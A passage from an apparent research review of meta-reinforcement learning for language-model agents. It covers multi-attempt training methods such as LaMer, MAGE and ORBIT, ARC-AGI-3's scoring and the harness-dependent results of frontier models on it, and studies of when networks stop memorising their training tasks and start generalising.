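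The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately on each of three tasks. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In Minesweeper, the player must uncover every safe square without hitting a mine. In Webshop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that also compares different actions taken from the same state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each attempt.

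| Task | Method | By attempt 1 | By attempt 2 | By attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

By the third attempt, LaMer led by 11.8 percentage points on Sokoban, 19.3 on Minesweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. Jiang and colleagues' abstract and project page list the gains as 11%, 14% and 19%, swapping the Minesweeper and Webshop figures. LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in Minesweeper and Webshop, so the method seems to trade some immediate success for later gains. AdA showed no such trade-off in XLand.

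These scores count a task as solved if any attempt so far succeeded, so they can't fall with more attempts. A model that learned nothing from its failures but played differently each time would also improve. Varying what LaMer keeps in memory gives better evidence that it learns from experience. A version that kept only its reflections solved 56.4% of Sokoban tasks by the third attempt, while one that kept only the raw record of its attempts solved 34.8%. The untrained model solved 12.1% when prompted to reflect between attempts, about the same as the 12.9% it solved with plain prompting.

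Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts to learn from. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because its attempts within a lifetime must run one after another.

### Rewarding only the last attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept LaMer's three attempts and written reflections but changed the reward. Each attempt earns its improvement over the previous one. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the scores of the three attempts, the total is

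R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

Only the last attempt counts, as when K in the objective J(θ) is the final attempt, so the model can use the first two to experiment. (In practice, MAGE also discounts later attempts by 0.6, which leaves some reward for early success.)

MAGE also adds opponents. In noughts and crosses, the model trains against players that search ahead, players with fixed habits and players that move at random. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it meets cautious, aggressive and intermediate players. The model faces one opponent for a whole lifetime and must infer that opponent's type from the games. Because beating a random player is much easier than beating a good one, training compares each lifetime only with others against the same opponent. Mixing opponents within these comparisons reduced success at noughts and crosses from 67.2% to 54.7%.

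Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method. The table shows success rates by the end of a lifetime, on tasks and against opponents like those in training.

| Task | Reflection without training | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 24.2% | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 64.8% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 39.1% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
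| Sokoban | 43.8% | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Webshop | 3.9% | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

The poker result is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the untrained model was already within one percentage point of the theoretical maximum of 65.6%. The noughts and crosses result is more informative, because both methods that train across attempts clearly beat GiGPO.

The table also casts some doubt on LaMer's original results. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and Webshop, two of the three tasks where Jiang and colleagues had found a large advantage for LaMer. Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, a mode that Jiang and colleagues had turned off. Still, the benefit of training across attempts seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

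### How new were the held-out tasks?

All the results above come from the kinds of task the models trained on. Jiang and colleagues also trained LaMer on four types of household task in ALFWorld and held out two others. On cooling an object and putting it somewhere, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On placing two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. However, the held-out tasks were similar to the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere.

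MAGE's held-out tests all use games it trained on. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, it solved 91.4% of puzzles with one box and 46.1% with three. At noughts and crosses, it faced a stronger search-based opponent than any in training, and its draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100% over a lifetime. In poker, it reached the highest success rate possible against a near-optimal player. Yang and colleagues present the last two results as generalisation to unseen opponents, but such strong players have few weaknesses to find. The results therefore show sound play, but not whether MAGE would discover and exploit the habits of a new kind of opponent.

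*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* gave its method, ORBIT, a harder test. It trained one model on five games (rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack) and tested it on two it had never trained on: the code-breaking game Mastermind and a maze in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. Each lifetime had three attempts, and the reward was the number of successes, so the model had a reason to repeat a solution as well as to find one. The trained model sometimes summarised its earlier failures in its reasoning, although it was not instructed to write reflections.

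The main comparison used Qwen3-8B, with a baseline trained on the same five games one attempt at a time. The table gives the success rate on the third attempt alone. This is stricter than LaMer's measure because it can fall as well as rise.

| Held-out game | Untrained model | Single-attempt training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Mastermind resembles Wordle, one of the training games, in that the player must find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. None of the training games involves finding a way through a space, so the maze is the better test of a general ability to learn. ORBIT gained 33 points on the maze, but single-attempt training alone gained 23, so training across attempts added 10. On Mastermind it added 38, which means it helped far more on the game that resembled a training game.

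Larger models gained more, mostly on later attempts. After ORBIT training, Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on the average of the two games, even though GPT-5.2 ran at high reasoning effort. For the comparison of model sizes, the researchers reported the version of each model with the best third-attempt success, which makes the results look somewhat better than those of an ordinary training run. They limited each lifetime to three attempts because the model's context could hold only about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas AdA kept improving for 13 attempts.

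### From repeated attempts to related tasks

An agent rarely repeats exactly the same task at work, and more often faces a series of different tasks in the same environment, like a programmer fixing one bug after another in the same software. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts RL² to this situation. In one example, the agent uses four buttons labelled A to D to cross a frozen lake while avoiding holes. Each button's direction differs between environments but stays the same across tasks within one environment. Each task has a new map, and between tasks the model writes itself a hint to carry forward.

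Training raised Qwen3-8B's success from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. First-task success can't go much higher, because an agent that doesn't know the buttons may step into a hole before it can learn them. To get these results, Chen and colleagues had to assign credit more precisely than ORBIT, which gives every action in a lifetime the same total reward. That approach failed on the frozen lake in early experiments, so they instead scored each task only by its own reward and those of later tasks.

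The model trained on the frozen lake also got better at computer-terminal tasks, which it had never practised. But it did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, so this gain doesn't show that it was learning from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that the terminal tasks in a series may have had too little in common.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses games designed so that the researchers know exactly what pattern the rounds share. In one, the agent must guess a number between 1 and 1,000 in each of ten rounds, but the answer is always 592, 781 or 926. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still started from the middle of the range in the ninth round. In another version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that all nine earlier answers had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but its first guess in the next round was 5,365.

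The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on series of games and compared it with a version trained on single games. To find out where the series-trained model's advantage came from, they had one model play the first few rounds of a number-guessing game and then gave the record to the other. Replacing the single-game model with the series-trained one in the later rounds raised the reward in those rounds by 13% to 30%. Making the same swap in the early rounds, when the model gathers evidence, raised the later reward by only 1% to 17%. In this game, training on series improved the model's use of its experience more than its exploration.

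Much of this skill did not transfer to games outside the training set. A model trained on series from four games, including number guessing, scored 7.92 out of 10 on number guessing, up from 2.97 before training. A model trained on only the other three games scored 3.57.

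## How quickly do frontier models learn games they have never seen?

Mittal and colleagues could choose which games to leave out of their model's training. To run a similar test on the strongest commercial models, researchers have to invent new games and keep most of them secret, so that no model can have practised them. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, did this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026. The best model's score was 0.5% at launch and had reached 100% by November.

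### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell, though each game uses only some of these controls. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation never tells the player the rules or the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

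The player therefore has to find out what each control does, which shapes are objects, and what completes a level. Completing a level is the only clear sign of success, so the reward is sparse, as in AdA's world, although AdA, unlike this player, was given its goal.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine new rules with earlier ones, so what the player learns carries over between levels, as in the frozen-lake tasks. ARC Prize aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the introductory ones.

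### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few actions an agent needs to solve an unfamiliar environment, compared with people meeting it for the first time. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, not 50%. A level score can't exceed 115%, which stops one lucky shortcut from making up for several poor levels. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.)

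Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The final result is the average over all games. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

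The score counts only actions in the game. A model can reason for an hour or run a program between two moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation it uses.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and gave each person one attempt at each game they played. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best person's count, but one lucky early choice could affect the score too much.

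The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two testers finished each game. The replay counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. A level's baseline excludes people who never complete it, so on hard levels it reflects the stronger players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%, so an agent that scores 100% is well above a typical person.

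### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps secret but has to send to the companies' servers during testing. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model two weeks later.

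OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Google and Anthropic models passed 97% within ten weeks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores for three of the later models, and the table compares these with the highest score ARC Prize gives for each model.

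| Model | Date listed (2026) | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Some other recent models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, gets 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets 78.1% and 5.8%, respectively. Apparently, a model can be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still be poor at collecting its own evidence. But ARC Prize doesn't list the harness used for each score, so some of this gap may come from memory.

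Astra also needed few actions. At maximum reasoning effort, with its state preserved, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

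The comparison somewhat favors Astra. ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they finished and nothing for using fewer moves, and people can often press a key to see what happens faster than they can think it through. Astra could think at length before each move and kept written notes, while the testers had no scratch pad. The thinking was also expensive. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

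A low action count may mean that Astra learns more from each action than people do, or that it starts with better guesses about how such games work and has less to learn. Earlier sections distinguished these explanations by comparing an agent's first attempt with its later ones, but ARC-AGI-3 can't do this because it combines exploration and execution in one number.

### The same model with a better memory

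The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning and uses compaction to condense a long history so that the model can continue from it.

OpenAI had identified the problem in July, when its staff could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on these small puzzles after beating the game Pokémon FireRed. They found that Sol was working out each game afresh at every move, because its context included its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, and people can need about 50 actions for a single late level.

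Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction. It also produced a sixth as much text, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch each time.

The results for Astra are even clearer. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
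| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, so much of the extra reasoning with the standard harness was probably making up for lost memory. The top row is a little surprising, because a model with reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose by more than 60 points. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game itself.

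This test isolates memory better than DeepMind's test with AdA, because Astra's weights were the same in both columns, whereas DeepMind had to train a separate network for each kind of memory. It still doesn't isolate memory completely, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness also puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. Training mattered for AdA too, since extra memory didn't help it unless DeepMind had also trained it on longer lifetimes.

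ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed at first about which harness was fair. ARC Prize had chosen a minimal one so that every model would face the same conditions, and it still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI argued that the test should match how people actually use its models. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are available to any customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" in giving different companies' models different settings, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores for both the minimal harness and the general-purpose settings.

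### Writing down the rules

Astra's notes show some of what it learned. In a game labelled s5i5, the player clicks on controls to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and Astra developed its own shorthand for this. The note "9−=(39,4)" records where to click to shorten the mechanism with colour number 9, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a three-step plan. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like this but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. Claude Opus 5 had already turned games into algebra in July, including equations for reflections, and The Decoder reported that this was new to the researchers testing it.

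A model that can run code can also turn its notes into a working copy of the game. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where patrols would go. Another program compared these predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

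Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a whole harness around this idea. Their system, Schema, has a language model divide the work into two problems:

- **State grounding.** The model decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter, such as position or colour.
- **Mechanism discovery.** It works out how each action changes those objects and writes the rule as a program.

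Schema then runs the program against the recorded history of the game. If the program predicts something that didn't happen, the model revises the program. Once the predictions match the history, the model plans inside the program and carries out the plan in the real game. When the game does something unexpected, the model revises the program and the plan.

This saves actions in two ways. The agent can check each new version of the rules against every move so far, which can rule out a wrong version without another action. The scoring rules also don't penalize planning. If a level takes ten moves with five choices each time, there are nearly ten million possible sequences, and a program can search through them before the agent makes its first move.

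EfficientZero also planned with a learned model of its game, but it had to train that model from scratch on up to 100,000 actions. A language model can already write a program about objects, walls and collisions, so it has much less to learn.

Schema scored 95.4% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model scored 13.3% on those games with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.0%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the secret ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them.

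In an earlier experiment, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, which shows that the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Because of that failure, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper rejects specially built harnesses as a measure of general progress.

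### Open models on limited hardware

ARC Prize also runs an annual competition that requires entrants to publish their code. Their systems have no internet access during evaluation, so they can't call GPT or Claude. The final scores come from another 55 games, which ARC Prize guards more closely than the semi-private ones.

The team Tufa Labs won a trial competition in summer 2025 with a score of 12.6% on three hidden games. Its agent used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored by choosing those actions. This is better than random exploration, but the agent still relied on chance to find a solution.

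By June 2026, Tufa Labs was leading with an agent called The Duck, which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model to write and run Python code as it plays. The agent can view the board as an image, as text or one region at a time, and it discards its oldest messages when its context is full. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made the agent worse and that most of its gains had come from better base models and image input. The second- and third-placed entries used a somewhat larger model that took images of the board as input and chose its next moves directly. The third-placed entry had its best run with nearly all of its added components turned off.

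Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with 72.6%, according to Faisal. No one won the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs' score comes from a different leaderboard, so this doesn't put the entry ahead. The entry fit a model with 176 billion weights onto a single graphics card and had nine hours to play.

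Frieder's agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and scripts it might reuse, which remain available when the model's context fills up. These files work rather like a belief, although the agent never assigns probabilities to the remaining possibilities. It has no learned exploration policy, and nobody trained its weights on the test games. After six hours, one of Frieder's two chosen submissions for ARC-AGI-3 did switch to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices without singling any out.

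These scores are close to the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra gets with the standard harness. But the competition agents were built for ARC-AGI-3 and played different games, so the similar scores don't mean the models inside them are as capable as Astra.

### Had training already covered such games?

ARC Prize keeps its test games secret so that models can't memorise them. But a model could have been trained on thousands of similar games, and ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks.

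In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company could cover nearly every puzzle of this kind. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles no longer differ much from ones the model has practised, so it has little left to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this has happened with frontier models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

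The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Gemini had clearly been trained on ARC-AGI material, but the test falls well short of showing that it practised on millions of puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 had been public for years, and a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages and code.

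ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 with this problem in mind. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games because a program that replays human moves gets 100% on them.

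This makes it hard to prepare for a particular game, but a company could still generate many grid games with hidden rules and train on them. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and promises to discount it "to the extent possible", but it can't inspect a company's training data. OpenAI's July post and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra both leave open whether OpenAI's models had trained on similar games.

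The indirect evidence on whether special training explains the gains is mixed. The standard-harness score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, as one might expect if OpenAI had started training on such games. Google and Anthropic reached nearly the same level soon afterwards, which could reflect either a general improvement in reasoning or a decision by all three companies to train their models in the same skill. Schema's results are better evidence against special training as the main explanation, because models released before Astra could already solve almost all of the public games when they had a good memory and a way to test their ideas. However, nobody has shown that those older models could do the same on the secret games.

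If Astra practised on games similar to the test games, its score would still be evidence of very fast in-context adaptation. AdA trained on billions of tasks from the same generator that produced its test tasks, and it still had to discover each new task's hidden rules by experiment. But Astra's score would be much weaker evidence that it can learn a kind of game nobody prepared it for, which is what ARC Prize set out to measure.

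ARC Prize treats Astra's result as real progress towards generalisation but does not call Astra an AGI. It says the games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a narrow format, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas.

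## What must the training tasks contain, and how are they simplified?

ARC Prize suspects that AI companies trained models on huge numbers of grid puzzles. Such training can teach a model either those particular puzzles or a general way to solve new ones, depending partly on the puzzles. For example, an agent trained on ten mazes can store ten routes in its weights, recognise each maze by its first few corridors and follow the matching route, but those routes won't help it in an eleventh maze. With a million mazes, the routes may no longer fit in the network, and learning to search becomes easier than memorising them.

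Researchers have to supply those million mazes, though, and each one must take little compute to run. According to *XLand-100B* (2024), most meta-RL research therefore used either very simple task distributions or a few hard tasks.

### From memorising to learning

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a network needs before it stops memorising them. They trained Transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example has eight random inputs, x, and an output y = w·x + noise, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w plus a random error. The network sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output before seeing it.

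A network that has memorised its training tasks w₁, w₂, … should estimate the hidden list as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the inner sum runs over the examples so far. The better a training task fits the examples, the more weight it gets. A network that has learned regression in general should use the examples alone:

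ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y contain the inputs and outputs so far and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. With one input instead of eight, each task is a line through the origin. If the training lines had slopes of 1 and 2 and the new examples lie on a line with a slope of 5, the memorising estimate ends up at 2, while ridge regression soon gets close to 5.

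Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising estimate and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. More training on the same tasks brought a network closer to memorising if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which the researchers put between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression if it was above. Larger networks had a higher threshold, as one would expect if they can store more tasks.

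These results complicate the earlier explanation of why RL² works. Ortega and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained network becomes Bayes-optimal for its training distribution. If that distribution is a finite list of tasks, the Bayes-optimal strategy is to memorise the list. The networks above the threshold could solve new tasks because they had not reached the optimum on the training tasks.

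Later studies disagree about whether the threshold is permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues found that memorisation keeps growing with longer training even above the threshold, and that the time a network takes to switch from generalising to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. Their results suggest that a large task set delays memorising but does not rule it out.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence of two thresholds in the number of training tasks, K. The networks predicted sequences that jump between ten states, and each task had its own table of jump probabilities. Below the first threshold, a network memorised the tables. Between the two, it first learned a general method, because the necessary circuit formed sooner, and later switched to memorising. Above the second threshold, K₂, it apparently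 couldn't store the tables reliably and kept the general method. Just below K₂, the general method lasted for a time roughly proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)². Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes the method last about four times as long, so it is hard to tell from an experiment of limited length whether a network will keep the method permanently or only for a very long time.

However, Gibson and colleagues point out an advantage of memorising tasks, which is that recognising a known task takes fewer observations than working out a new one. An agent trained on a narrow set of tasks can therefore adapt faster than a general one, as long as it only faces tasks from that set.

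### Which differences matter

Training on a million nearly identical tasks may help no more than training on a few. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how much they differ. They used regression with ten inputs, so each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space. They drew training tasks only from directions within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, like the part of a globe within a certain distance of the North Pole.

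When the angle was below about 120°, the networks did well only on directions inside the training region. Above that, they did well on every direction, including the opposite pole. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135°. Goddard and colleagues emphasise that the networks generalised to the whole space after training on part of it, but that part was large. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a given one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. The result is still meaningful, because tasks near the opposite pole were about 55° or more from the nearest training task. Some generalisation also appeared at 45°, where the training region held less than 1% of directions.

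They then trained 480 networks with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, the networks memorised the training tasks. Many similar tasks were enough for them to handle new tasks of the same kind, but they needed many varied tasks to handle the whole space. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the switch from memorising to generalising also occurs when the training tasks share some structure, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks the researchers test.

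Robot experiments suggest that varying one aspect of the training tasks helps most when that same aspect is new at test time. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in eight scenes with training on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes worked 6.6 percentage points better in unseen scenes, while varying the objects worked 9.4 points better on unseen objects. Object variety was more useful overall.

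*Meta-World* (2019), a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, was an early attempt to supply this kind of variety. Its designers argued that an agent trained only on variations of a single task is unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if it has never encountered one. Adding more training tasks helps on this collection, but *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entirely new tasks remain hard for every method it tested.

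### What AdA needed from its tasks

DeepMind tested how the size of the task pool affects AdA by training some copies on 200 million tasks (4,000 landscapes, each combined with 50,000 games) and others on 25 billion (50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games). A game is a goal and a set of production rules. After 25 billion training steps, the agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The difference was greatest on the tasks where the agents scored lowest, and it was greater for a model with 75 million Transformer weights than for one with 23 million. DeepMind suspects that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

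The agents with the smaller pool never got through its 200 million tasks. Each accepted task ran for 30 lifetimes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps allow at most about 11 million tasks. These agents probably overfitted to parts of tasks rather than whole tasks. With 11 million tasks, the average landscape would appear about 2,800 times in the smaller pool and about 220 times in the larger one.

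Another experiment varied the complexity of the tasks while keeping their number similar. One set used 4,000 landscapes, and the other used a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects. In the empty room, models with more than 42 million Transformer weights did worse than smaller ones. With varied landscapes, performance kept improving with model size up to at least 75 million weights. This suggests that a large model needs complicated tasks to make use of its size, but the evidence is weak. The two sets of agents also had different teachers, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* acknowledges that the effects of the teacher and the tasks can't be separated.

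### Choosing what to practise

At any given moment, most of the 25 billion tasks are too hard or too easy to be of much use to AdA. Biedenkapp notes that training on randomly varied environments often needs a curriculum to give stable results, since the same action can help in one environment and do harm in another.

DeepMind compared choosing training tasks at random with two curricula. The simpler curriculum, no-op filtering, runs AdA ten times on a proposed task and also runs a player that does nothing. It accepts the task if AdA's scores vary, differ enough from the idle player's and aren't too high. For example, it rejects the task if AdA met the goal for at least 40% of the time in more than half of its ten attempts.

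The other curriculum is prioritised level replay (PLR), which *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced. DeepMind modified a later version from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). It keeps an archive of up to 1,000 promising tasks and works as follows:

1. With probability 0.8, the program draws a new task from the pool. AdA plays it, but its weights don't change.
2. The program scores the task by how wrong AdA's expectations were. At each step, the error is |r + γv′ − v|, where v is the return AdA expected, r is the reward it received, γ is the discount factor and v′ is the return it expects from the next step. The score is the average error over the last attempt of the lifetime, adjusted for how large such errors usually are on that attempt.
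3. If the new task scores higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it goes into the archive. When the archive is full, the lowest-scoring task drops out.
4. With probability 0.2, the program instead picks a task from the archive, and AdA trains on it for 30 attempts. The program then updates the task's score.

The choice in step 4 depends mostly on the scores but also on how long ago the program last picked each task:

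P = 0.8 × P(score) + 0.2 × P(staleness).

Suppose the archive holds three tasks with score-based probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program last picked them 10, 30 and 60 draws ago. The staleness probabilities are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the final probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third task's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which keeps its score from becoming outdated.

The error can measure how useful a task is for training because it is large on tasks that AdA solves only some of the time. When AdA always fails a task or has mastered it, the reward it predicts is close to the reward it gets, so the error is small. DeepMind used the error from the last attempt because large errors on the first are normal while AdA is still exploring. A task with random rewards would also keep producing errors without teaching AdA anything, but XLand's tasks involve little randomness.

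Both curricula clearly beat choosing tasks at random, whether AdA had one attempt or many, and AdA needed fewer training steps to reach the same score. PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially when AdA had many attempts.

Both curricula automatically selected simpler tasks first and harder ones as AdA improved, although neither measures how complicated a task is. For example, the number of production rules in the selected tasks grew. PLR can only choose among the tasks it receives.

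### What all the tasks have in common

XLand 2.0 has at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but they share several simplifications. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed for testing, not training, has many of them too.

| Feature | XLand 2.0 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 40 seconds per attempt | A few minutes for most games, about 20 at most |
| Goal | One relation between two things, given to the agent in code | Hidden from the player |
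| Scoring | A program checks the goal at every frame | A program detects completed levels and counts actions |
| Time | The world runs at 30 frames per second | Nothing changes until the player acts |
| Mistakes | A reset restores the world after each attempt | The player can restart a level |
| Easy start | The curriculum favours simple tasks early in training | The first level is easy |
| Possible to solve | The generator builds in a solution | At least two testers finished every game |
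| Speed | About 400 years of play in four weeks of training | At least 1,000 frames per second |

(The figure of 400 years assumes that each of AdA's 100 billion training steps is one of its decisions, which it makes 7.5 times a second.)

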